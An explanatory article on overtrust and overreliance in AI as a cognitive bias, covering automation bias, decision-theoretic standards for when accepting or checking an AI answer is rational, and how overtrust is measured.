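# Overtrust in AI as a Cognitive Bias

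## What do overtrust, reliance and cognitive bias mean?

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) is having more confidence in an AI system's output than its reliability warrants, where reliability is the probability that an output of a given kind is correct. Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in autopilots, alarms and diagnostic aids decades before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. Researchers disagree about whether overtrust belongs with the established cognitive biases, such as anchoring (the pull of a first number on later estimates), partly because they use "trust" to mean several different things.

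In an experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026), reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult a chatbot, but hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Suppose the chatbot gives the ball's price as ten cents instead of the correct five, with fluent reasoning, and the participant enters ten cents without having been told how often the chatbot is right.

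An observer sees only that the participant entered the same wrong answer the chatbot gave. The participant may have thought the chatbot was nearly infallible, which would be overtrust. But someone with a low opinion of chatbots might have entered the same answer because the puzzle did not seem worth a minute's work, and someone else might have reached ten cents alone and read the chatbot's output as agreement.

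### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish four concepts in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Actual trustworthiness consists of the properties that make a system worth trusting, such as accuracy. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's estimate of those properties. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to rely on the system. Trusting behaviour is what the person then does, such as handing over a task or changing an answer after reading the system's advice.

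In the standard psychological model, each of the four influences the next, but only loosely. People judge competence quickly and from little evidence, so a system can seem better or worse than it is. Making a system's workings easier to inspect does not reliably make people trust it more; Everett and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. People's behaviour can also show more or less trust than they report. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. Researchers therefore cannot use a trust questionnaire to measure what people accept from an AI system, or use a record of what people accept to measure their trust.

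Most automation researchers use the definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes it as the attitude that an agent, possibly a machine, will help a person achieve his or her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust because workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the machine also affect whether a person relies on it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller fully but have no time to switch it on.

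Lee and See then define overtrust as trust that exceeds the automation's capability. Distrust is trust that falls short of it, and calibration is the match between the two. They add two refinements that matter a good deal for chatbots. Resolution is how sharply trust changes when capability changes, and it is poor when a person trusts excellent and mediocre systems almost equally. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function of a system rather than to the whole system.

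Authors use these terms differently. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that what Lee and See call trust is close to what an older, widely cited model of trust in organisations calls perceived trustworthiness. That model reserves the word "trust" for the willingness to be vulnerable. These differences matter less if overtrust is defined as the amount by which a user's confidence in an answer exceeds the accuracy of answers of that kind. If a user thinks an answer is 95 per cent likely to be right, and such answers are right 70 per cent of the time, the overtrust is 25 percentage points.

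People can rely on automation too much or too little. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and called its neglect or underuse "disuse", which they attributed largely to false alarms. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. With AI answers, overreliance means accepting outputs that one should not accept, which researchers usually measure by counting the wrong answers people accept. Underreliance means rejecting correct outputs.

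People can over-rely on a system without overtrusting it, though many authors treat overreliance as overtrust in action. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, use the two words as near synonyms. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task with a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. On average they put the accuracy of the aid's directives at about 82 per cent, when the true figure was 94, yet they still followed about four of its six wrong directives. They over-relied on the aid without overtrusting it, at least on average, so a remedy that lowered their opinion of it would have addressed the wrong problem. Alberdi and colleagues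 (2009) also object to the word "over-reliance" because, in their view, it suggests a single cause for errors that have several, and so leads organisations to adopt training and new procedures that leave some of the causes unaddressed.

### When an error becomes a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic, rather than random, departure of judgement from a stated standard of correct reasoning. Philosophers have debated whether the definition needs a standard. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the two positions. On a functional account, a bias is an assumption that goes beyond the evidence and narrows the range of conclusions a person considers. Such assumptions are neutral in themselves, and nobody could reason without some of them. On a norm-theoretic account, drawn from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, a bias is a systematic departure from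 a genuine norm. Psychologists who mean to criticise overtrust by calling it a bias need the norm-theoretic account.

A single wrong acceptance is therefore weak evidence of overtrust. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of every 100 questions correctly, and a user alone would get 70 right. The user cannot tell which five of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and would make five errors by accepting every answer or thirty by ignoring the chatbot. An experimenter who looked only at the five errors would see a user accepting false answers, even though the user had followed the better of the two policies.

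Evidence of a bias has to come from many answers, with errors that lean in one direction. A person who overestimates a chatbot's reliability on one occasion and underestimates it by the same amount on the next is inaccurate but not biased, whereas repeated overestimates do indicate a bias. This test requires a sound standard for what counts as "too high", and choosing one is hard. Some researchers already write as if the general direction were settled, and *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust (2025)* treats a human "baseline" of overtrust as a psychological reality. Researchers have also studied the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion. As Jovchevski and colleagues note, people who have watched an algorithm make a mistake often discount its advice afterwards, even where it outperforms human judgement. To establish a baseline of overtrust, researchers would have to show that people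 overtrust AI on average even when such cases are included.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the heuristics-and-biases approach, which compares people's judgements with rules of logic and probability and traces recurring errors to mental shortcuts, or heuristics. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka applied this approach to cockpit automation. They proposed that an automated cue can itself serve as a shortcut. For example, a pilot who sees an engine warning may act on it instead of seeking and weighing other information. They called this tendency automation bias and divided the resulting errors into two kinds.

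An error of commission occurs when a person follows a wrong automated instruction, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. The standard example is shutting down a healthy engine because the computer recommends it. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when a pilot on autopilot overlooks a slow loss of altitude that the altimeter shows. Chatbot users can make both errors. A student who copies a nonexistent reference from a chatbot makes an error of commission, while a tenant who signs a lease after the chatbot's summary left out a penalty clause makes an error of omission.

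People also miss things when they work without automation, so Mosier and Skitka had to show that automation made a difference. Skitka compared students' responses to the same simulated events with and without an automated aid, and those who had the aid missed more of the events that it failed to announce. She then asked whether automation bias "is in fact, a bias", using a method borrowed from Kahneman and Tversky. Their vignettes have a known correct response, so any consistent departure from it counts as bias. In one, two travellers miss their flights, one by thirty minutes and the other by three. Both suffer the same loss, but many readers expect the one who was three minutes late to feel worse.

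In Skitka's version, readers imagined an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. The scenario stated how often each source was correct. Preferring the computer even when the gauges were more reliable would have been a classic bias, but on average readers did not do this. Skitka concluded that people who make errors of commission mostly fail to look at the other evidence, rather than looking at it and discounting it. Her result gives that conclusion only limited support, because a written scenario shows readers both sources without their having to look for them and states how reliable each one is. People working with a real system seldom have either advantage.

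Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is within reach. In the strong form, the person pays attention to that evidence but follows the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues connect the weak form with saving effort and the strong form with overtrust. The boundary is less clear in practice, because overtrust can also lead a person to skip checking the evidence.

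Several neighbouring terms cover overlapping ground:

- **Complacency** is poorer detection of a system's failures when automation does the work than when a person does it by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found it mainly where other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They argued that it shares underlying processes with automation bias, while other researchers keep the two apart.
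- **Cognitive offloading** is the deliberate transfer of a defined piece of mental work to a tool, as when someone uses a calculator for a long division. It implies no error.
- **Cognitive surrender** is Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both the person's intuition and the person's deliberation.

Shaw and Nave describe surrender as deeper than offloading because the user stops evaluating the answer as well as working it out. They identify surrender by a pattern in people's accuracy, which rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong. People who had decided for good reasons to defer to the AI would show the same pattern, so the behaviour alone does not justify the judgement implied by the word "surrender".

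### Can anyone trust an AI?

Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI at all. They argue that trust is a relationship between persons. To trust someone is to count on their good will or their readiness to honour a commitment, which is why a breach of trust feels like betrayal and not just disappointment. An AI system has no good will and makes no commitments. On this view, people can rely on it as they rely on a chair, but "trust in AI" is "conceptual nonsense", a phrase that Everett and colleagues quote. Critics add that talk of trustworthy machines does harm because it can draw attention away from the companies that build them and are responsible for what they do.

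Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right about what trust is, people may still treat AI systems as things they can trust, and considerable evidence suggests that they do. People apply social rules to computers and attribute personalities to them. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This does not refute the philosophers' objection, but a psychologist needs to know only whether people have this attitude toward AI, not whether AI deserves it.

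The objection mostly doesn't apply to overtrust, meaning excess confidence, since a person can put too much confidence in a thermometer without crediting it with good will. It still partly applies when people trust a system for more than its accuracy. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system works well, from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. A user who accepts a chatbot's answer because the chatbot seems honest is making an inference that suits a human adviser better than a program. The user could make this inference even with a fair estimate of how often the program is right.

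### What generative AI changes

Mosier and Skitka's pilots used aids that gave a warning or recommended an action, which they could check against gauges on the same panel. A chatbot gives an open-ended answer in prose, usually with reasons. Those reasons look like a check on the answer, but they come from the same system, which can argue fluently for a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave suggest that speed, fluency and an air of authority lead users to bypass their own reasoning.

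The second change is that reliability is harder for users to judge. An engine monitor does one job, so an operator can learn roughly how often it fails, but a general-purpose AI system does thousands of jobs, some far better than others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called this unevenness "jagged" in the *International AI Safety Report*, noting that leading systems at the start of 2026 answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture. The tasks a system fails at can also change with each new model, so a user's experience goes out of date.

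A single figure for reliability can therefore mislead even a careful user. Suppose a chatbot is right 98 per cent of the time on four fifths of a user's questions and 58 per cent of the time on the harder fifth, or 90 per cent overall. A user who believes it is right "about nine in ten" times is correct about the average, but overestimates its accuracy by 32 points on the harder questions and underestimates it by eight on the rest. In Lee and See's terms, the user's trust is well calibrated to the system as a whole but lacks specificity. The user overtrusts the chatbot only on the harder questions, and can avoid this only by knowing which type of question they are asking.

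Open-ended answers also make the definition of automation bias harder to apply, because it assumes that contrary evidence is accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could, with enough thought, recognise that it contradicts the machine. The bat-and-ball puzzle meets this condition. If the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the pair costs $1.20 rather than the stated $1.10, so the participant can find the mistake with one addition. A patient who asks a chatbot whether two medicines interact may have no comparable evidence. Accepting a wrong answer is then automation bias for the participant but not for the patient, although the patient may be more overconfident.

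## When is accepting an AI answer a mistake and not a sensible shortcut?

Nobody has time to check everything, so accepting an AI answer unchecked may be sensible. Researchers use four standards to judge whether it was a mistake: whether the answer was wrong (outcome), whether the user's confidence exceeded the system's reliability (calibration), whether a rational person with the same information would have acted differently (expected payoff), and whether the user ignored relevant evidence (process). The same decision can be a mistake by some of these standards but not others.

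### Four standards

Most experiments use the outcome standard, which is easy to apply because the experimenter knows the right answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that users cannot know the outcome when they decide. It asks whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. In another example, two loan applicants have identical records, and an AI predicts that neither will default. One defaults and the other repays. By the outcome standard, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although the officer had the same information in both cases.

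Even an ideal user sometimes accepts wrong answers. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which an AI system's answers are correct 80 per cent of the time, partly correct 10 per cent and wrong 10 per cent, and the best policy is to accept them unchecked. If a partly correct answer counts as half an error, the ideal user has an overreliance score of 0.15. The user's regret, which is the payoff lost by not following the best policy, is zero. The two measures also ranked users differently in the paper's simulations. On hard tasks, simulated users of a poor AI had the highest overreliance score (0.28, against 0.12 for users of a good one), but users of the good AI had more than twice as much regret. Users of the poor AI had less regret despite accepting more bad answers because they would also have done badly alone.

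The calibration standard avoids judging users in hindsight. A user who is 90 per cent confident in answers that are right 90 per cent of the time meets it, whichever answers turn out wrong. But the standard covers only belief. Skitka's students underestimated their aid and still followed most of its wrong directives, which shows that a person can meet the standard and still act badly. Some researchers turn it into a rule about behaviour. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely accepted view that an expert should follow a system that is 80 per cent accurate in about 80 per cent of cases. Taken literally, this is poor advice. If the expert alone is right 60 per cent of the time and cannot tell which AI answers are wrong, following the system in a random 80 per cent of cases gives 76 per cent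 accuracy, while always following it gives 80 per cent. Mikhaylova and colleagues similarly object that following the system at the right overall rate does not help unless the expert knows in which cases to follow it.

Fok and Weld prefer a version of the payoff standard that they call strategy-graded reliance. A person should accept the AI's recommendation when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. If someone is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 99.999 per cent, following the AI when unsure is appropriate, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Whether reliance is appropriate depends on what the person knows. A camera's automatic exposure usually works but can fail on snow, so an experienced photographer who recognises the situation should override it, while a beginner may have no reason to.

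Applying the payoff standard also requires knowing what the person values, including time and effort. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that AI advice can make final decisions worse even when people respond to it optimally, because they then gather less information themselves. Suppose a wrong answer means a loss of 100 units, and research that takes time and effort worth 12 units makes a person working alone 95 per cent accurate. The expected total loss is 17 units. If a free AI answer is 90 per cent accurate, accepting it carries an expected loss of 10 units. Research could save at most those 10 units, so it is no longer worth 12. Skipping it lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent but also reduces the expected total loss from 17 units to 10. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the AI had made the person careless.

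For some judgements, such as decisions about hiring, social welfare and the risk that an offender will reoffend, the right answer may not be known for years, if ever. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose judging the reasoning in these cases by whether the person weighed the AI's suggestion together with other relevant information, especially information the system did not have. Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias also applies to the reasoning, so it can identify a person who ignored the evidence and was lucky. But if the definition leaves out the time and effort of checking and the quality of the evidence, every shortcut counts as a mistake, even though a doctor may lose nothing by not rechecking scans that the software reads better than she does.

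The payoff standard is the best of the four for deciding whether accepting an AI answer was a mistake, because it accounts for both the information a person had and what it would have taken to get more. It is also the hardest to apply, since researchers have to work out what an ideal decision-maker would have done.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a contradiction in how reliance is usually measured. People helped by an AI system often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet most of their errors are wrong AI answers that they accepted, which suggests that they follow it too much.

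Their solution separates how often people follow the AI from how well people choose when to follow it. It covers only cases in which the person has already answered and the AI disagrees, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whose answer the person adopted. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI. Overreliance is a level above that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and underreliance is a level below it.

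Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 questions, and on each question one of them is right. The AI is right 90 per cent of the time on 50 questions of a recognisable type, and 30 per cent of the time on the other 50. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers, and never following it gives 40. Guo and colleagues call the better of these scores, 60, the rational baseline. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI only on the first type and get 80 right, which is the rational benchmark. Knowing when to follow the AI can therefore add up to 20 correct answers.

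Now suppose the person follows the AI on 40 questions of the first type and 20 of the second, and gets 64 right. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI exactly 60 times would choose all 50 of the first type and ten of the second, and get 76. Guo and colleagues divide the person's shortfall of 16 at this point:

- **Reliance loss** is the gap between 80 and 76, which comes from following the AI 60 times instead of 50. As a share of the 20 available answers, it is 0.2.
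- **Discrimination loss** is the gap between 76 and 64, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. As a share of the 20, it is 0.6.

This person over-relies on the AI, but three quarters of the loss comes from something else. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this caused little of the loss. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so lowering their general trust in it would not have fixed most of the problem. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they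 would have done better in every condition by always accepting its answer.

The ideal decision-maker in these calculations is a demanding standard. Because almost every test question was unique, the main calculation gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight about each one, which can exaggerate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that a coarser calculation that grouped similar questions supported the same conclusions. Their payoffs also leave out effort, so a participant who could have told good advice from bad by spending five more minutes on each question shows a loss even if the improvement wasn't worth the time.

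### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule brings effort in. Let *r* be the reliability of an answer, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, *d* the chance that a check catches and corrects an error, and *c* the cost of checking, in the same units as *L*. Accepting the answer unchecked costs (1 − *r*) × *L* on average. Checking costs *c* every time, plus (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*) × *L* for the errors that slip through. The check lowers the expected total when

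(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. If *L* is 100, *d* is 0.8 and *c* is 5, the two sides are equal when 1 − *r* is 5/80, or 6.25 per cent, so the break-even reliability is 93.75 per cent. The user should check the answer if reliability is below that level and accept it if reliability is higher.

| Reliability | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of checking | Better choice |
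|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 9 | Check |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | Check |
| 93.75% | 6.25 | 6.25 | Either |
| 97% | 3 | 5.6 | Accept |
| 99% | 1 | 5.2 | Accept |

A user who follows this rule with a chatbot that is 97 per cent reliable accepts every wrong answer it gives. That is 100 per cent overreliance on the usual measure, the share of wrong answers accepted, yet no other policy in the table would do better. With a chatbot that is 90 per cent reliable, the ideal user checks everything and still accepts one in five wrong answers, because the checks miss some.

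Under this rule, overtrust does damage when it leads someone to skip a worthwhile check. A user who believes that *r* is 99 per cent when it is 97 still makes the right choice, but one who believes it is 97 per cent when it is 90 skips checks that would have saved three units each. Many larger overestimates would do no harm because they don't cross the break-even point. Calibration errors therefore matter most near that point, which moves with the stakes. If *L* is 1,000 instead of 100, anything less than 99.4 per cent reliable is worth checking. If *L* is ten, even a chatbot that is right half the time is not worth checking, although the user might do better to ignore it.

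Users can usually make a partial check instead of a full one. In the example, a full check is not worthwhile at 97 per cent reliability, but a quick glance that takes half a unit and catches 30 per cent of errors would save 0.9 units on average. Even when redoing a calculation is not justified, a person may have no good excuse for missing an absurd total.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this kind of effort in a model of a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. The model defines a "verification surplus" as the AI's error rate times the chance of detecting an error times the gain from redoing the task, minus the effort of checking. The gain accounts for the effort of redoing the task and the chance that the worker also gets it wrong. In this model, a small difference in checking ability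 can move a worker abruptly from one of the three options to another.

An employee and an employer can also rationally disagree about when to check an AI's answer. In the example above, suppose that a wrong answer causes a loss of 100 units for the hospital but only 40 for the employee who passes it on. The hospital wants answers checked whenever the AI is less than 93.75 per cent reliable, but checking is worthwhile for the employee only below about 84 per cent. If the AI is 90 per cent reliable, the employee skips checks that the hospital wants. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation and show that it can happen without any bias or false belief. Training the employee about cognitive biases would address the wrong problem, because the cause is the employee's incentives.

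### When the user does not know the reliability

Users of AI rarely know *r*, but for a single answer only its expected value matters, because the expected loss is proportional to the error rate. Suppose a user thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be 99 or 91 per cent reliable. Its expected reliability is 95 per cent, which is above the break-even point, so the user should accept a single answer unchecked.

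A user with hundreds of questions to come benefits from finding out early which chatbot they have, because checking every answer from the worse one saves 2.2 units per answer. Fifty checks would find between three and four errors on average with the worse chatbot, while with the better one they would find none about two times in three. Each early check loses a net one unit on average, or 50 in all, but knowing which chatbot it is gains up to 1.1 units per answer on average, or 550 over the next 500 questions. A user who never checks is therefore making a mistake, even though skipping the check looks correct for each question on its own.

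Information is worth getting only if it could change what the user does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tests this in language models, which had to decide whether to pay for a trial of a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping both trials was the best choice in 32 scenarios, and running one was best in 42. In 17 scenarios, neither trial would have lowered later costs even if it had been free, because no result could have changed the decision. In one example, six of seven models paid for a trial they should have skipped.

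People also have to learn from what the checks reveal. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), which presents a mathematical model but no new experiment, treats a person's estimate of reliability as a weighted average of what they were told and what they have seen. If they were told that reliability is ρ, give that statement the weight of κ observed answers, and have since seen *m* correct answers out of *n*, their estimate is (κρ + *m*)/(κ + *n*). Suppose someone is told that an assistant is 95 per cent reliable and gives that statement the weight of 20 answers. If they then see seven correct answers out of ten, their estimate falls to about 87 per cent, which is low enough to make checking worthwhile in the checking example.

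Trattner's formula applies where people find out after each answer whether it was right, which chatbot users often don't. In Biswas's model, users learn the truth about the AI only when they verify an answer, and using an answer unverified gives them a weaker, overly optimistic signal. Users who overestimate the AI's reliability can then keep overestimating it, because they skip the checks that would correct them.

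The one-answer rule leaves out another benefit of checking. In Trattner's model, each check also exercises the skill of judging evidence, so a person who copies answers from an excellent assistant may later judge worse without it. Trattner cites a randomised experiment in which some high-school students had free use of a chatbot while practising mathematics and others had none. When all of them later sat an exam unaided, the chatbot group scored lower. Where a user needs to keep a skill, this benefit counts in favour of checking and raises the break-even reliability.

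### Is overreliance a strategic choice?

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in roughly this way, they should check more when checking is easier or a right answer pays more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80 per cent of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone did about as well, at 83.5 per cent.

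The first study varied the size of the maze. When participants saw only the AI's chosen exit, they over-relied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones, as the theory predicts, because larger mazes take longer to check. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and a wrong path passed through a wall. The highlighting made no difference in easy mazes, where checking already took little effort, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but did not find one.

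The next two studies varied the explanation. Participants over-relied less when they saw a highlighted path than when they followed written directions such as "left, up, right". In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In the fourth study, participants over-relied less when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze than when they earned one cent. In the fifth, they gave up more of a possible reward to get explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

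The studies of explanations could also be read another way, because a path that turns blue at a wall catches the eye and would help even people who were not weighing whether to check. The pay study is better evidence of choice, because the bonus changed neither the maze nor how visible the error was. It also shows that participants in a laboratory may have little to gain by checking. The AI erred on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the mazes, so a perfect check was worth at most a quarter of a cent with the low bonus of one cent and about 10 to 12 cents with the high one. At the studies' usual pay of 20 cents a minute, participants would earn the first amount in less than a second and the second in a little over half a minute. The low bonus therefore gave them almost no financial reason to solve a 50-by-50 maze themselves.

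Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic decision and not an inevitable feature of human thinking. The evidence shows more firmly that overreliance isn't inevitable than that it is strategic. People may check more when they have more reason to, yet still check far too little. To show that people choose well, researchers would have to compare how much they check with how much they should, but these studies only compared conditions with each other. The task was also a low-stakes puzzle that some participants enjoyed.

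The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) that researchers tend to see systematic bias where there is only random error or "no verifiable error at all". In his view, critics who judge behavior by a rule of logic or statistics must first show that the rule's assumptions fit the problem. His alternative, ecological rationality, studies which mental shortcuts succeed in which environments. His later essay *The rationality wars* describes many so-called biases as functional in the real world. Accepting a chatbot's answer could likewise be a useful shortcut where chatbots are usually right and checking is slow.

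Gigerenzer also finds little evidence that the alleged biases do harm. He cites a review of more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory a trader could take money from such people indefinitely, but none of the studies showed anyone being exploited this way. He adds that this lack of evidence does not show that the biases are harmless.

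His criticism applies only partly to experiments on AI advice, where the standard is usually a correct answer rather than an abstract rule of consistency. Both the harm of accepting a wrong answer and the benefit of accepting a right one are therefore clear. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same whatever the share of right answers, people would gain on average from any chatbot that was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave concede that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational.

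But the payoff standard compares accepting an AI answer with the best policy available, not just with unaided work, which is a low bar. One addition is enough to expose a wrong answer to a puzzle like the bat-and-ball problem. Participants who did that addition could have kept the gains and avoided much of the loss. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them after each one whether they were right, the pattern persisted. Some of those participants may still have judged the effort not worth the money, but that is harder to believe the more a check pays and the less effort it takes.

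The main weakness of the cost-benefit defence is that it needs a reasonable estimate of *r*. Participants in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues could form one because, before the test, they practised with the AI, which erred on a fifth of the practice mazes, and learned each time whether their answer was correct. A person who asks a chatbot about tenancy law or a drug interaction has usually had no such training. If that person takes *r* to be 99 per cent because the prose is fluent, skipping the check is sensible given that estimate, but the estimate is itself a mistake of overtrust.

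Accepting an AI answer unchecked can be a mistake even when the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy is cautious. By their own estimate, the students in Skitka's study could expect about 18 per cent of their aid's directives to be wrong. If looking at the gauges was certain to expose a wrong directive, each look was worth up to 18 per cent of the loss from an error. Unless looking badly hurt their performance on the other tasks, following the aid unchecked was a mistake by the payoff standard, and overtrust does not explain it.

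### When the AI is more accurate than its user

The more accurate an AI system is, the stronger the case for accepting its answers. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 83 per cent of very hard cases, while physicians working without it correctly diagnose 36 per cent. In 100 such cases, a physician who always deferred to the system would accept 17 wrong diagnoses, and one who always ignored it would make 64.

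Deferring is clearly better than ignoring the system, but the physician can also check. With the earlier figures for *L*, *d* and *c*, a check at 83 per cent reliability saves 13.6 units, more than the five it takes. This assumes that a check corrects 80 per cent of errors, which is optimistic for someone who solves about a third of the cases alone. If the physician would correct only 20 per cent, the check saves 3.4 units and is no longer worthwhile. Checking is therefore less useful when a system outperforms its users, because the system makes fewer errors and its users are less able to correct those that remain.

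Higher stakes would normally restore the case for a check, and a missed diagnosis can cost far more than a few minutes of a physician's time. But the simple rule assumes that checking never does harm, whereas a physician can also reject a correct diagnosis. If *h* is the chance that a check turns a right answer into a wrong one, checking pays only when

[(1 − *r*) × *d* − *r* × *h*] × *L* > *c*.

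If *r* is 0.83 and *d* is 0.2, the part in brackets is negative when *h* exceeds about 4 per cent. The check then introduces more errors than it removes, and higher stakes make it more harmful. This holds for the average case. A physician who knows something about the patient that the system does not, or who has seen many cases of a rare disease, may be right to overrule the system, but those occasions are hard to recognise.

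Greater accuracy also makes reliability harder to learn from experience. Even if their checks catch every error, a user would need to check about 300 answers in a row and find none wrong to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 is wrong. Few people will do that for each type of question they ask. Users of very accurate systems therefore depend on published test results to estimate *r*, and those averages may not reflect the system's accuracy on their own questions.

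## How is overtrust measured?

Measuring overtrust requires comparing how reliable a person thinks an AI system is with how reliable it actually is, but experiments often omit one of the two. Some researchers ask people how much they trust a system but never compare their responses with the system's accuracy. Others record only how people use the system's answers, which shows how much they rely on it, but researchers then have to guess how reliable people think it is.

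### Asking people

In a typical trust questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with a few statements. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four, each rated on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". The second statement is about the AI's intentions, so a person could disagree with it and still expect every answer to be right.

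*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short version. Scores on both change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short version predict how much people intend to rely on the system. But researchers can't tell from a score of six out of seven alone whether someone trusts a system too much or too little, because no point on the scale corresponds to a percentage of correct answers.

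Self-reports are also weak evidence of what people do. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found in an experiment that, of several kinds of trust, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only weakly (a standardised coefficient of 0.209). Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they trusted AI little because it invented facts and was poor at mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily.

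Trust ratings can rise even when an AI's advice gets worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify images with advice from a mock AI, and made the advice worse partway through. Afterwards, participants reported more trust in the advice and less distrust of it than before.

Asking people whether their trust in AI is justified does not show whether they overtrust it. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, who rated how much they trusted a system they had used and how well their trust matched its performance. Those who trusted the system more also tended to rate their trust as better matched. People who overtrust a system would also give high ratings for both, because they believe it deserves their trust. Rehman acknowledges that the survey cannot show whether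 anyone's trust was actually well calibrated.

It is better to ask participants how often the AI is right and subtract the true figure from their answer. By this measure, Skitka's students had an average overtrust of minus 12 percentage points, meaning they underestimated the system's accuracy. The result can depend on when the experimenter asks. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments, in each of which the system's accuracy stayed constant. Participants who checked how it detected objects in images thought it was getting worse, while those who checked how it classified texts thought it was getting better.

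A single estimate also hides differences between types of question. Experimenters can avoid this by asking people how likely each answer is to be right. They can then check, for example, whether about 90 per cent of the answers rated 90 per cent likely to be right were in fact right. This method comes closest to measuring overtrust as defined, but it requires many answers, and rating one answer may make people treat the next more carefully.

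### Counting what people do

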